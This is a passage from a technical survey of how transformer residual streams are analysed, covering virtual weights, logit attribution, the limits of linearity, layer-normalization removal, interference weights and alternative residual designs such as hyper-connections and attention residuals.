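Every layer of a transformer adds to the same vector whatever the weights are, so an analyst can rely on this structure before looking at a particular model. It concerns the steps inside the network, whereas a preference for simple functions concerns the network's outputs. In very small transformers, the additive structure lets researchers turn the weights into readable tables. Researchers disagree about how much it helps with full-sized models, where nonlinear blocks produce most of the terms in the sum.

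### Expanding a one-layer model

Elhage and colleagues started with a transformer that has one attention layer, no MLP and no layer normalization. Substituting the embedding into the attention equation, and the result into the unembedding, gives the scores at position $i$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
s_i &= W_U\Big(W_E\,t_i+\sum_{h}\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}^{h}\,W_O^{h}W_V^{h}W_E\,t_j\Big)\\
&= \underbrace{W_UW_E\,t_i}_{\text{direct path}}+\sum_{h}\underbrace{\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}^{h}\,\big(W_UW_O^{h}W_V^{h}W_E\big)\,t_j}_{\text{path through head }h}
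\end{aligned}
$$

On the direct path, the current token's embedding goes straight to the unembedding. The product $W_UW_E$ is a table with a column for each current token and a row for each possible next token. Nothing from other positions enters it, so it can only store which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Each head adds one more path, described by two tables. The output-value table, $W_UW_O^hW_V^hW_E$, shows how attending to a given token affects every output score. The query-key table, $W_E^\top (W_Q^{h})^\top W_K^hW_E$, gives the attention score for every pair of tokens, ignoring word order. Together they describe patterns of three tokens. For example, a head at "in" may attend back to "keep" and raise the score of "mind".

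The tables also explain some mistakes. Suppose one head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. The output-value table depends only on the earlier token, "keep", so the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their trained models. They also found that in 10 of one model's 12 heads, attending to a token mostly raised that same token's score, in effect copying it.

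The tables are still hard to read. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each has 2.5 billion entries. The attention weights within a head also sum to one, so a high score for one token takes attention away from the others. A head could stop copying names in computer code by attending to a keyword whose output-value entries are near zero, and someone reading only the entries for names would miss this. The model's output scores are a linear function of the tokens only if one records the attention weights from a run and holds them fixed.

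The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. With 12 heads per layer, a two-layer model has 169 paths: one direct, 24 through a single head, and 144 through two heads. A twelve-layer model has about 23 trillion. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, the two-head paths contributed little to the predictions. First-layer heads mattered more by influencing where second-layer heads attended, which the expansion doesn't capture because it takes the attention weights as given.

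MLP blocks are a bigger obstacle, because their activation functions do not distribute over a sum. ReLU turns $2+(-1)$ into 1, but applying it to 2 and −1 separately and adding the results gives 2. One can expand the paths into a neuron and the paths out of it, but not a path through it.

### Virtual weights and credit for an output

The same multiplication links components that are many layers apart. Suppose neuron $u$ in layer 3 writes along its column $w_{\text{out},u}$, and neuron $v$ in layer 20 reads with its row $w_{\text{in},v}$. Ignoring layer normalization, the strength of the direct connection between them is

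$$w_{\text{in},v}^{\top}\,w_{\text{out},u}$$

Elhage and colleagues call such products *virtual weights*, because they aren't among the model's stored parameters. If the column is $(2,1,0)$ and the row is $(1,-1,3)$, the virtual weight is 1, and an activation of 4 in layer 3 adds 4 to the later neuron's input. The 16 layers in between can remove this contribution only by adding vectors that cancel it.

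Because layers add to the same vector, we can also try to divide credit for a prediction among them. Without the last layer normalization, the output scores (logits) would be $W_U$ times a sum, and each component's output $c$ would contribute exactly $W_Uc$. Researchers call this calculation *direct logit attribution*. In a model with layer normalization, they usually treat the divisor from the original run as a constant.

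Holding the normalization divisor fixed can give a component the wrong credit. Suppose, for simplicity, that normalization divides a vector by its length. The final state is $(3,4)$, with length 5, and the output score is the second coordinate after division, 0.8. One component contributed $(3,0)$. With the divisor held at 5, it gets zero credit because it added nothing to the second coordinate. But without it, the state would be $(0,4)$, the divisor would be 4, and the score would be 1. The component's true direct effect is therefore $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$.

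Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much this matters in GPT-2 Small by comparing the attributions for its attention heads with the heads' true direct effects. On 1,000 text sequences, the average difference was 49% of the average size of the effects. Even an exact direct effect omits everything a component does by changing the input to later blocks.

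### Why a sum of outputs is not linearity

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as having a "deeply linear structure", and many researchers cite that structure as a reason to expect transformers to be readable. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. The state at any layer is the sum of the embedding and all earlier block outputs.
2. Every block starts by multiplying the state by a matrix, so each term in the sum makes a separate contribution to what the block receives.
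3. The unembedding is a matrix too, so each term makes a separate contribution to the output scores.
4. Analysts can therefore study the terms one at a time, and a change to one term has a simple, predictable effect on later states and on the output.

The sum is exact, and the claims about matrices hold apart from layer normalization's divisor, but the conclusion does not follow from them. The computer scientist John Hewitt explains why in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. The stream is linear in the block outputs, each with a weight of 1, but changing one output also changes the input to every later block, and those blocks respond nonlinearly.

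A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose the state is $(1,0)$ and the next block adds $(0,\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-0.5))$, where $x_1$ is the state's first coordinate.

| Change made before the block | State before the block | Block adds | State after the block | Change in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | |
| Add (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 1.5) | (2, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
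| Subtract (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, −0.5) |

In every row, the final state is the old state plus the block's output, but it is not a linear function of the old state. Subtracting a vector moves the second coordinate only half as far as adding it does, because the ReLU's output reaches zero and can't go any lower. If the function were linear, the two shifts would be equal and opposite.

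The general version appears in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026). *Steering* means adding a chosen vector $v$ to the stream, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to change a model's behaviour. If this happens at layer $\ell$, the final state is

$$x^{L}(\alpha)=x^{\ell}+\alpha v+R(\alpha)$$

where $R(\alpha)$ is the sum of everything the later blocks add after receiving the altered state. In the example, $R$ is $(0,1.5)$ for $\alpha=1$ and $(0,0)$ for $\alpha=-1$. The architecture guarantees the term $\alpha v$. It guarantees very little about $R$, which can amplify the added vector, cancel it or do something unrelated.

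Hewitt attributes most of the nonlinearity to MLPs and normalization, and some to attention, which brings in information from other positions. He also denies that an MLP writes to the stream linearly, because his equations apply a normalization after the output matrix. That argument holds only for designs that normalize a block's output. GPT-style models normalize the block's input instead, so an MLP's output is exactly a sum of the output matrix's fixed columns, weighted by neuron activations. Those activations still depend nonlinearly on the state, so his main objection applies to these models too.

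If the objection is right, the architecture does not justify methods that assume linearity. One such method is the *logit lens*, which applies the unembedding to a state from the middle of the network to see what the model would predict at that point. Hewitt advises judging these methods by their results.

He also argues that writing a network's state as a sum of block outputs doesn't make the network linear, since one can do this for any network. Without residual connections, the state at each layer is the latest block's output, which equals a sum that gives that output weight 1 and all earlier ones weight 0.

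That is correct, but the zeros make a difference to an analyst. When earlier outputs have zero weight, distant layers have no direct connection, so there are no virtual weights to calculate between them and no separate paths to expand. Transformers do have those paths. Mijoski and Karbevski (2026), in *Can an MLP Absorb Its Skip Connection Exactly?*, show that the difference is more than notation. They ask when an MLP plus its residual connection computes the same function as another MLP of equal width without one:

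$$x+\mathrm{MLP}_2(x)=\mathrm{MLP}_1(x)\quad\text{for all }x$$

For the MLPs in most current language models, which multiply two internal signals together, this never happens. Near zero, halving the input of such a block cuts its output to about a quarter, whereas $x$ only halves, so the block can't reproduce $x$. With plain ReLU or GELU, a match is possible only for a set of weights with zero volume. The proofs cover blocks without bias terms. A transformer block's additive form is therefore usually a property of the function it computes, although this doesn't make the function linear.

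Hewitt still thinks residual connections very likely make it easier for training to find functions that use the additive flow of information, which would explain why adding vectors to the stream works as well as it does. On this view, the benefit for interpretability comes from an inductive prior, not from algebra. Testing this requires removing or replacing the residual connections and comparing what the networks learn.

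### Taking out layer normalization

Layer normalization is one of the two main nonlinearities in Hewitt's account, but trained models depend on it very little. Baroni and colleagues removed it from all four sizes of GPT-2 (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters). They replaced the divisor, which varies from token to token, with a constant equal to its average, making the operation linear.

Replacing every divisor at once destroyed the model, so they replaced one, trained the model briefly until it recovered, and went on to the next. They also penalized differences in the stream's size between positions. As a control, they trained copies of GPT-2 for the same number of steps with normalization left in. The table gives the average loss on held-out web text, in nats (the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms).

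| Model | Original | Further training, with normalization | Further training, normalization removed | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.10 | 3.01 | 3.08 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.81 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.66 | 2.62 | 2.64 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.56 | 2.48 | 2.51 | 0.025 |

An increase in loss of 0.025 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 2.5% less probability on average. Longer training didn't eliminate this increase. On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, the altered GPT-2 XL had a median loss close to the original's, but very high losses on a tiny share of samples raised its mean loss to 130.

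The altered models were also overconfident. Some neurons in GPT-2's last MLP block have large output weights but favour no particular token. They can make the model less certain by increasing the divisor, which shrinks all the scores together. These neurons had no effect when the divisor was constant.

*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) extends the result by phasing out the normalizations together, using a gate that gradually closes. It reaches similar losses on all four sizes if the final normalization stays. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), removing all 25 normalizations from a trained model of GPT-2 scale raised the loss by 0.0087 nats. A model trained from the start with a substitute normalization ended 0.11 nats worse than the normalization-free one. Normalization may therefore matter a good deal for reaching a solution, even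 if the finished network hardly uses it. All of these normalization-free models began as normalized ones, so we can't tell from them what a transformer would learn if it never had normalization.

The gains for interpretability were uneven. The error in direct logit attribution fell from 49% to exactly zero, as the algebra requires. But Baroni and colleagues also tested *attribution patching*, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing part of the stream with its value from a different prompt. The estimate is accurate only if the rest of the network responds roughly linearly to the replacement. Many researchers had blamed layer normalization for the method's errors, yet removing normalization from GPT-2 Small did not reduce them. That fits Hewitt's objection well, because making the last step from the stream to the scores exactly linear leaves the effects of large changes earlier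 in the network just as hard to predict.

### Why adding vectors often works anyway

Steering often has the intended effect, and the two-dimensional example suggests one reason. The block's response is linear as long as the first coordinate stays above 0.5, so adding $(0.1,0)$ changes the result by $(0.1,0.1)$, and subtracting it changes the result by $(-0.1,-0.1)$.

Real models behave similarly. *Transformer Field Theory* (2026) added vectors of increasing size at a chosen layer and position. The output changed roughly in proportion to the vector's size, and adding two vectors together had roughly the sum of their separate effects. Beyond a certain size, the errors in both approximations grew. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) reports that small linear models predict how a change travels through the later layers more accurately in larger language models.

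A related test compares a layer's *Jacobian*, the matrix describing how its output responds to very small changes in its input, at different inputs. A linear layer would have the same Jacobian everywhere. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026), the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle layers.

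These measurements support steering with small vectors. They are weaker evidence about the effect of residual connections, since almost any neural network is close to linear over a small enough range. Stronger evidence would be a wider linear range than in a comparable network without them, but none of these experiments makes that comparison.

Similar changes to a network's final state can also have different causes. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors for individual layers of a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Vectors added at any layer before the last shifted the final state in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 (1 would mean identical directions). Further tests suggested that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms, and counted against the simpler explanation that the stream carries an early vector forward unchanged.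 Similar shifts in the final state are therefore not enough to establish that explanation.

### Connections that serve no purpose

Even if every block were linear, virtual weights would still have a problem, because the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are components writing to it and reading from it. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Those neurons can't all write in perpendicular directions, so some components receive signals from unrelated ones.

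In the earlier example of three features stored in a plane, 120 degrees apart, suppose a later block has one detector for each feature, which reads along that feature's direction. The virtual weight from each feature to its own detector is 1, and the weight to each of the other two detectors is −0.5. This makes nine nonzero connections, although only the three between features and their own detectors were needed.

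In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the surplus connections *interference weights*. They trained two small networks from different random seeds to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. An analyst who mistook interference weights for part of the mechanism would therefore find a different mechanism after every training run. In a more complicated version of the task, useful and useless weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not have separated them.

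In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same thing in a one-layer transformer trained on real text. The model has 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. It has no layer normalization, so multiplying its matrices gives exact virtual weights. The researchers replaced the MLP with a *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses sparse features (4,096 here) to predict a block's output from its input. They added back whatever the transcoder failed to predict.

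The full set of connections among tokens, positions, features and output scores comes to about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the number of parameters. The direct path alone has 16.8 million entries for pairs of tokens, all of which depend on about 2.1 million trained numbers. Training can't set each entry independently, so improving some changes others.

For example, when the model has read as far as "IN" in ACETYLCHOLINE, it should predict "E". The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The model still predicts "E", though no single path ranks it first. The direct path gives its highest score to "Mrs", attention to "ely", and the MLP to "ATION". "E" has the highest total because all three give it a fairly high score.

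Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each weight. *Helpfulness* is the average rise in the model's loss when one removes the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. *Effectiveness* estimates how much the weight changes the output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to an output token, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\left[s^2\,p(1-p)\right]$$

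where $s$ is the activation of the weight's source, $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the text. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a token with a probability of one half and about 0.0001 for a token with a probability of one in ten thousand. Other things being equal, the weight to the unlikely token would have to be 50 times larger to be equally effective. This is how the weight to "utions" can be the largest and still have about a thousandth of the effectiveness of the best weights from "IN".

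In general, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, although one feature that responds to Chinese text had its largest weights on pieces of Chinese characters, and these were helpful. Effectiveness was a much better guide to whether a weight was helpful. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and in each group of connections the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights were still a mix of helpful and harmful.

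The study examined only one model, so it doesn't measure how much interference a wider stream would prevent. It does show that a normally trained transformer contains large connections that only do harm, and the stream's limited number of dimensions is a convincing explanation for them.

Removing interference did not make the model readable to people. Turner and colleagues found that deleting the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by 0.01 nats, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. But that still left about 50 million of the 331 million virtual weights in a one-layer model. Cutting them to roughly the number of original parameters badly hurt performance. Deleting weights by helpfulness probably wouldn't work much better, because 48% of a random sample of 7,765 weights were helpful on average.

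Most of these were only slightly helpful, and about 2.4% of the weights accounted for 90% of the total. Keeping only those would still leave more than twice as many numbers as the original model has. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units. The same computation might need far fewer connections between other units, such as groups of tokens that share a language or a part of speech.

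## How residual connections divide the work between layers

Hewitt's conjecture is about how residual connections affect what a network learns. Many researchers have removed or altered the connections, but mostly to make training faster or more stable, and they often report only the loss.

### Small corrections to a shared state

A residual connection, also called a skip connection or shortcut, makes a block output $x + F(x)$, where $x$ is its input. If $F$ outputs zero, the input passes through unchanged. Without the connection, the block would need very particular weights to reproduce its input. Training normally starts from small weights, so each residual block changes its input very little at first.

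According to the *incremental refinement* hypothesis, when several solutions fit the data, training favours those in which each block makes a small correction to the state rather than rewriting it. A correction is small if $F(x)$ is short compared with $x$. *Rethinking the Shape Convention of an MLP* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes this preference as common to transformers and to image generators that remove noise step by step. Its experiments measure the quality of reconstructed images, not the size of the corrections.

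The hypothesis has consequences that one can check in a trained network. If block $F$ comes before block $G$, the result is

$$x+F(x)+G\big(x+F(x)\big)\;\approx\;x+F(x)+G(x)+G'(x)\,F(x)$$

Swapping the blocks changes only the last term, which becomes $F'(x)\,G(x)$. When both blocks make small, smooth corrections, that term is a product of two small quantities, so the order hardly matters. For example, if $x=1$, $F(x)=0.1x$ and $G(x)=0.1x^2$, running $F$ first gives 1.221 and running $G$ first gives 1.21. Deleting $G$ gives 1.1, a larger but still modest change. With blocks ten times as strong, the two orders give 6 and 4, and deleting $G$ gives 2.

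### Better solutions or easier ones

A skip connection could affect learning by changing which functions are best, or by changing which ones training can reach. Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, separate these effects in a very small network. It takes one number $x$ and assigns it to one of two classes according to the sign of

$$f(x)=a_0x+b_0+\sum_j a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_jx+b_j)$$

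The first two terms are the skip connection. Drabik and colleagues look for the networks with the smallest $\tfrac12\sum_j(a_j^2+w_j^2)$ among all those that classify every training point with a margin of at least 1. The skip connection is "free" because its weights don't count towards this sum.

They prove that the best functions are the same with and without the skip connection. But the connection changes the set of *KKT points*, the weight settings at which no small step that still fits the data gives a first-order improvement. With the connection, every KKT point is a global optimum, whereas without it some are worse than the optimum, so training could stall there.

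One example has four training points, at −2, −1, 1 and 2, with labels that alternate between +1 and −1. The best function joins the points with straight lines of slope −2, 1 and −2. Its objective value is the total change in slope, $3+3=6$. Without the skip connection, there are also plateaus of KKT points with objective values of 7 and 11, whose functions have unnecessary bends further out. Adding the connection removes both plateaus and leaves the minimum at 6.

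The proof relies on the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z$. It implies that reversing a neuron's direction changes the output only by a linear term, which the skip connection can cancel. The residual network therefore has paths of decreasing loss that the plain network lacks.

The theorem proves that a skip connection can affect which solution a network learns even when it leaves the best solutions unchanged. It covers networks with a single input and data whose labels switch at least three times. Its skip connection has trainable weights, whereas a transformer's copies the state with a fixed weight of 1. The theorem doesn't establish how quickly gradient descent reaches an optimum, or that deep networks learn small corrections.

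### Deleting, swapping and repeating layers

Early evidence for refinement came from image classifiers. In 2016, Veit, Wilber and Belongie proposed that residual networks behave like ensembles of shallower ones. A signal can go through each block or around it, so a network with 54 blocks has $2^{54}$ paths, most of which pass through about 27 blocks. On this view, residual networks are easy to train because short paths carry the gradient, as Huang (2026) explains in *Muon as a Residual Connection*. If each block on a path multiplied the gradient by 0.2, for example, long paths would contribute almost nothing, and most of the gradient would come through paths of around nine blocks.

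Veit and colleagues also deleted single blocks from trained networks. A residual network usually lost little accuracy, while the accuracy of a network without shortcuts fell to chance. But a network can still work after a deletion without being an ensemble of many independent predictors, because nonlinear blocks don't split exactly into separate paths. Huang mentions a rival view, in which the blocks are successive steps in solving a differential equation. Each block would still make a small correction, but the corrections would build on one another.

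Experiments on language models give similar results. *Cutting the Skip* (Ji, Martens and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Gromov and colleagues in which many of the deeper layers could be removed with minimal loss of performance. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining.

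In *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024), Sun and colleagues found that replacing all the middle layers with copies of one of them did much more damage than running them in a random order. If every middle layer made the same correction, the copies should have worked. The layers apparently make different corrections to a state they can all read.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that layers in the second half of the language models they studied contributed much less than those in the first. Layers at the same relative depth matched best between shallow and deep models, which suggests that the deeper models spread similar computations over more layers.

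These results fit incremental refinement, but they are weak evidence that residual connections cause it. The language models tested all had residual connections, and the image networks that Veit and colleagues compared also differed in other ways. Deleting a block is also an imperfect way to measure its contribution, since later blocks may compensate.

### Why later blocks can lose influence

*Pre-layer normalization*, which GPT-style models use, may also weaken late layers. Each block reads a rescaled copy of the state but adds its output to the unscaled state. Suppose the embedding and every block output have length 1, and each output is at right angles to the state so far. By Pythagoras' theorem, the state's length is then 10 after 99 blocks, so the hundredth block turns it by only about 6 degrees, compared with 45 for the first. Normalization removes the state's length, so later blocks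 respond to its direction, and the hundredth block has much less influence than the first.

The training signal also weakens as the state grows, because a small change in a block's output affects the normalized state in inverse proportion to the state's length. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, call the problem dilution and attribute it to adding all layer outputs with the same fixed weight.

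In real models, the outputs differ in size. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the norm of GPT-2 XL's residual stream grew by an average of about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or roughly fivefold in total. MLP outputs grew at the same rate, as did attention outputs until about layer 30. Part of this growth came from the weights. When Heimersheim and Turner fed the MLPs random inputs of constant size, the outputs still grew with depth from layer 30 to 43. Later blocks in GPT-2 XL thus offset much of the dilution by writing larger vectors.

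Those larger vectors reduce the relative size of everything written earlier. Heimersheim and Turner suggest that this is useful because, with normalization, a block can easily outweigh old information but has difficulty subtracting it exactly. A reader of their post objected that this explanation has little connection to the measurements, which show how the stream grows but not why. In some other models, the stream shrinks at certain depths, so blocks can at least sometimes cancel earlier contributions.

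### Transformers without skip connections

Removing every skip connection from an ordinary transformer usually stops it from learning. In *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023), the training loss of a 36-block model without them got stuck at around 7.5. A modified form of attention made such models trainable, but according to *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025), they needed about five times as many training steps to match a standard model.

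Removing the residual connections around attention does more harm than removing those around the MLPs. In an untrained head, the attention scores are nearly equal, so each position receives close to a plain average of the positions it can see. Without a residual connection, that average replaces the position's state instead of adding to it, and the positions become hard to tell apart. *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (2026) tested this in a GPT-style model with 124 million parameters. The loss was 4.58 with all connections in place, 6.04 without those around the MLPs, 7.57 without those around attention, and 7.58 without either. *Always Skip Attention* (Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues) found the same asymmetry in vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens.

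Carefully chosen starting weights can do much of what a residual connection does. In *Cutting the Skip*, Ji and colleagues set the initial query and key matrices so that each position attends more to itself. They also chose initial value and output matrices whose product stretches all directions equally. Each attention block therefore starts by roughly preserving its input, as a residual block does. With these weights and SOAP, an optimizer that uses information about the curvature of the loss, a vision transformer without residual connections reached 80.8% accuracy on ImageNet. The standard version, with residual connections, reached 80.1% with SOAP and 80.3% with the more common optimizer AdamW.

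*Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023) provides similar evidence. It removed the skip connection around attention, then recovered most of the lost training speed by limiting how far the value and output matrices moved from their starting values. A bias toward staying close to the original state can therefore come from the weights and how they change, as well as from an explicit connection. The experiment measured only training speed.

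Ji and colleagues also examined what their vision models had learned. They trained smaller models without labels and used the activations to locate the main object in each picture. The scores below are for the VOC2012 image collection, after 300 rounds of training.

| Model | AdamW | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| With skip connections | 32.3 | 49.4 |
| Without skip connections | 53.5 | 63.2 |

Removing the residual connections raised the score with both optimizers, by 21 points under AdamW. But switching the optimizer raised the standard model's score by 17 points. The models without residual connections also had the special starting weights, which the standard models lacked, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

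Results on a second task were mixed. Ji and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the frozen activations to label the regions of an image. With AdamW and activations from a single layer, removing the skip connections raised the score on VOC2012 from 56.3 to 62.3 but lowered it from 23.7 to 22.5 on ADE20K, which contains more complex scenes. When the classifier could use several layers, the network without them scored slightly higher on ADE20K too. Their explanation is that skip connections mix coarse and fine information within each layer, whereas the layers of a plain network form a stricter hierarchy. Objects also had clearer outlines in coloured maps of the plain network's activations.

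A milder change is to weaken the shortcut. In *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took an image model that learns by filling in hidden patches and multiplied its shortcut by a factor that decreases with depth. The accuracy of a linear classifier on the model's activations rose from 67.8% to 72.7%, so the change affected how easily information could be extracted from the activations, not only the loss. Neither this result nor those of Ji and colleagues covers language models.

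*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) reports that training gives residual transformers a few extremely large activations, while models without residual connections can keep their activations close to a bell curve. This makes the residual-free models easier to compress to low numerical precision, though with some loss of accuracy. Keeping the activations in that distribution also requires suitable starting weights and a second-order optimizer.

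### Letting the model weight earlier outputs

Other designs keep the additive structure but no longer give every earlier output the same weight. Let $f_l$ be the output of block $l$, with $f_0$ the embedding. Before normalization, the input to block $m$ is then

$$u_m=\sum_{l<m}c_{ml}\,f_l$$

The designs differ in the coefficients $c_{ml}$.

| Design | Coefficients |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Always 1 |
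| No skip connections | 1 for the latest block, 0 for all others |
| Hyper-connections | Learned; vary with the token |
| Manifold-constrained hyper-connections | Learned and never negative; vary with the token |
| Attention residuals | Learned, positive and adding up to 1; vary with the token |

*Hyper-connections*, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, replace the residual stream with several parallel streams, typically four. They form the rows of a matrix $X_l$, and each block updates them by

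$$X_{l+1}=H_l^{\text{res}}X_l+(H_l^{\text{post}})^{\top}F_l\big(H_l^{\text{pre}}X_l\big)$$

The row vector $H^{\text{pre}}$ combines the streams into one input for the block, $H^{\text{post}}$ distributes the output among them, and the matrix $H^{\text{res}}$ mixes the streams directly. Substituting each update into the next gives

$$c_{ml}=H_m^{\text{pre}}\,H_{m-1}^{\text{res}}\cdots H_{l+1}^{\text{res}}\,(H_l^{\text{post}})^{\top}$$

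for every block $l\ge1$. This is a single number, so hyper-connections in effect give the model a volume control for each pair of blocks.

The long product of mixing matrices can be unstable. If every matrix amplified a signal by 5%, the signal would grow about 66-fold over 86 blocks. To prevent this, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced *manifold-constrained hyper-connections* (mHC) in 2025. In mHC, the entries of each mixing matrix are non-negative and every row and column sums to one, so the matrices can't amplify the streams. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3-Flash use this design.

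Trained models don't necessarily use all their streams. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, studied small language models with four streams and a less compute-intensive version of the constraint. One stream came to supply most of each block's input and receive most of its output, and after the first layers the mixing matrices stayed near the identity, so the streams hardly mixed. Fixing most of these matrices to the identity during training barely changed perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on text like the training data. It went from 26.22 to 25.93 in the medium model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in the large one. But on another text collection, the large model's perplexity rose from 50.95 to 55.15.

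The four streams start as identical copies, so nothing in the design determines which will dominate. Alimaskina and colleagues suggest that a small early advantage grows because a stream that receives more output becomes larger and then contributes more to later inputs. When they gave the copies slightly different, trainable scales at the start, the imbalance shrank and perplexity improved. The collapse therefore depends on both the starting state and the architecture. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) also found mixing matrices close to the identity in three versions of the constrained design.

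A much larger model uses its streams differently. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and 43 layers. A typical block used about two of the four streams. Streams 0 and 1 dominated most block inputs in the first half of the network, and streams 2 and 3 dominated most in the second half. The streams' contents also differed, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.4 after the first layer.

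Zhao and colleagues then replaced mixing matrices in the trained model with the identity matrix. Doing this in the later half of the network raised perplexity by only 1.9%, but doing it in the earlier half raised it by 41%. Replacing each early matrix with its average across tokens raised perplexity by only 0.2%. Mixing is therefore important early in this model, but the same fixed mixture works for nearly every token.

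Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested in *Ablate and Rescue* whether streams with similar contents do the same job. In an mHC model with 781 million parameters, they set two streams to zero, restored one, and measured how much of the damage to the output probabilities this repaired. When they removed streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 repaired 82% of the damage on average, while restoring stream 1 repaired 67%, even though the two streams had fairly similar contents. Comparing the contents of streams is therefore a poor substitute for intervening on them. The model was weak, and passed a check of its factual knowledge on only 65 of 21,919 prompts.

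*Attention residuals* choose the coefficients by a softmax over earlier outputs, in the way that ordinary attention chooses among token positions. In the notation of *Depth Memory* (2026), simplified slightly,

$$c_{ml}=\frac{\exp\big(q_m^{\top}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(f_l)\big)}{\sum_{k<m}\exp\big(q_m^{\top}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(f_k)\big)}$$

where $q_m$ is a learned vector belonging to block $m$. Because the coefficients sum to one, the input is a weighted average and can't grow merely because there are more layers. In *Attention Residuals*, Chen and colleagues report more uniform output sizes and gradients across depth, along with better benchmark scores, in a model with 48 billion parameters. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses the method, and Raschka puts its cost at about 4% in training and 2% in use.

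Storing every earlier output takes a lot of memory, so a grouped version adds up the outputs within each group of layers and chooses among the group totals. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), for instance, each group covers four transformer layers. Grouping may make additional layers less useful. *DepthBench* (2026) finds that full attention residuals and unconstrained hyper-connections benefit from additional layers more clearly than the grouped version and mHC do. The grouped version's coefficients suggest why. Until the first group is complete, the model gives almost no weight to the running total, so the layers in that group each receive little besides the embedding and work in parallel instead of building on one another.

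### Whether the changes make networks easier to interpret

None of these experiments tests whether people can understand one design better than another. *Cutting the Skip* reports clearer object outlines in a layer's activations, but these don't show the steps that produced the activations. For hyper-connections, Alimaskina and colleagues come closest. They used one sparse dictionary for all four streams and assigned each feature to the stream in which its dictionary vector was longest. From layer 4 onward, most features were assigned to the dominant stream. That stream also had the largest activations, which may have lengthened its vectors. Even if the assignments are right, they locate features without measuring how easy they are to explain, and the study had no single-stream model for comparison.

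Multiple streams make existing tools harder to apply because, as Peng and colleagues point out, most interpretability methods assume a single residual stream. An analyst can still use the formula for $u_m$ to calculate virtual weights. If the coefficients from a run are recorded and held fixed, the virtual weight between two neurons is the usual product multiplied by $c_{ml}$. But this weight can differ from token to token. The near-constant mixing in DeepSeek-V4-Flash should reduce that variation, though the read and write weights still depend on the token.

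Some researchers have begun to adapt interpretability tools. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) applies the logit lens to each stream separately. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) trains different streams on different objectives, which might make each stream's role easier to recognize. Researchers could test readability properly by training models that differ only in their residual connections and comparing how accurately the same methods explain them.

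## Why some coordinates carry meaning and others do not

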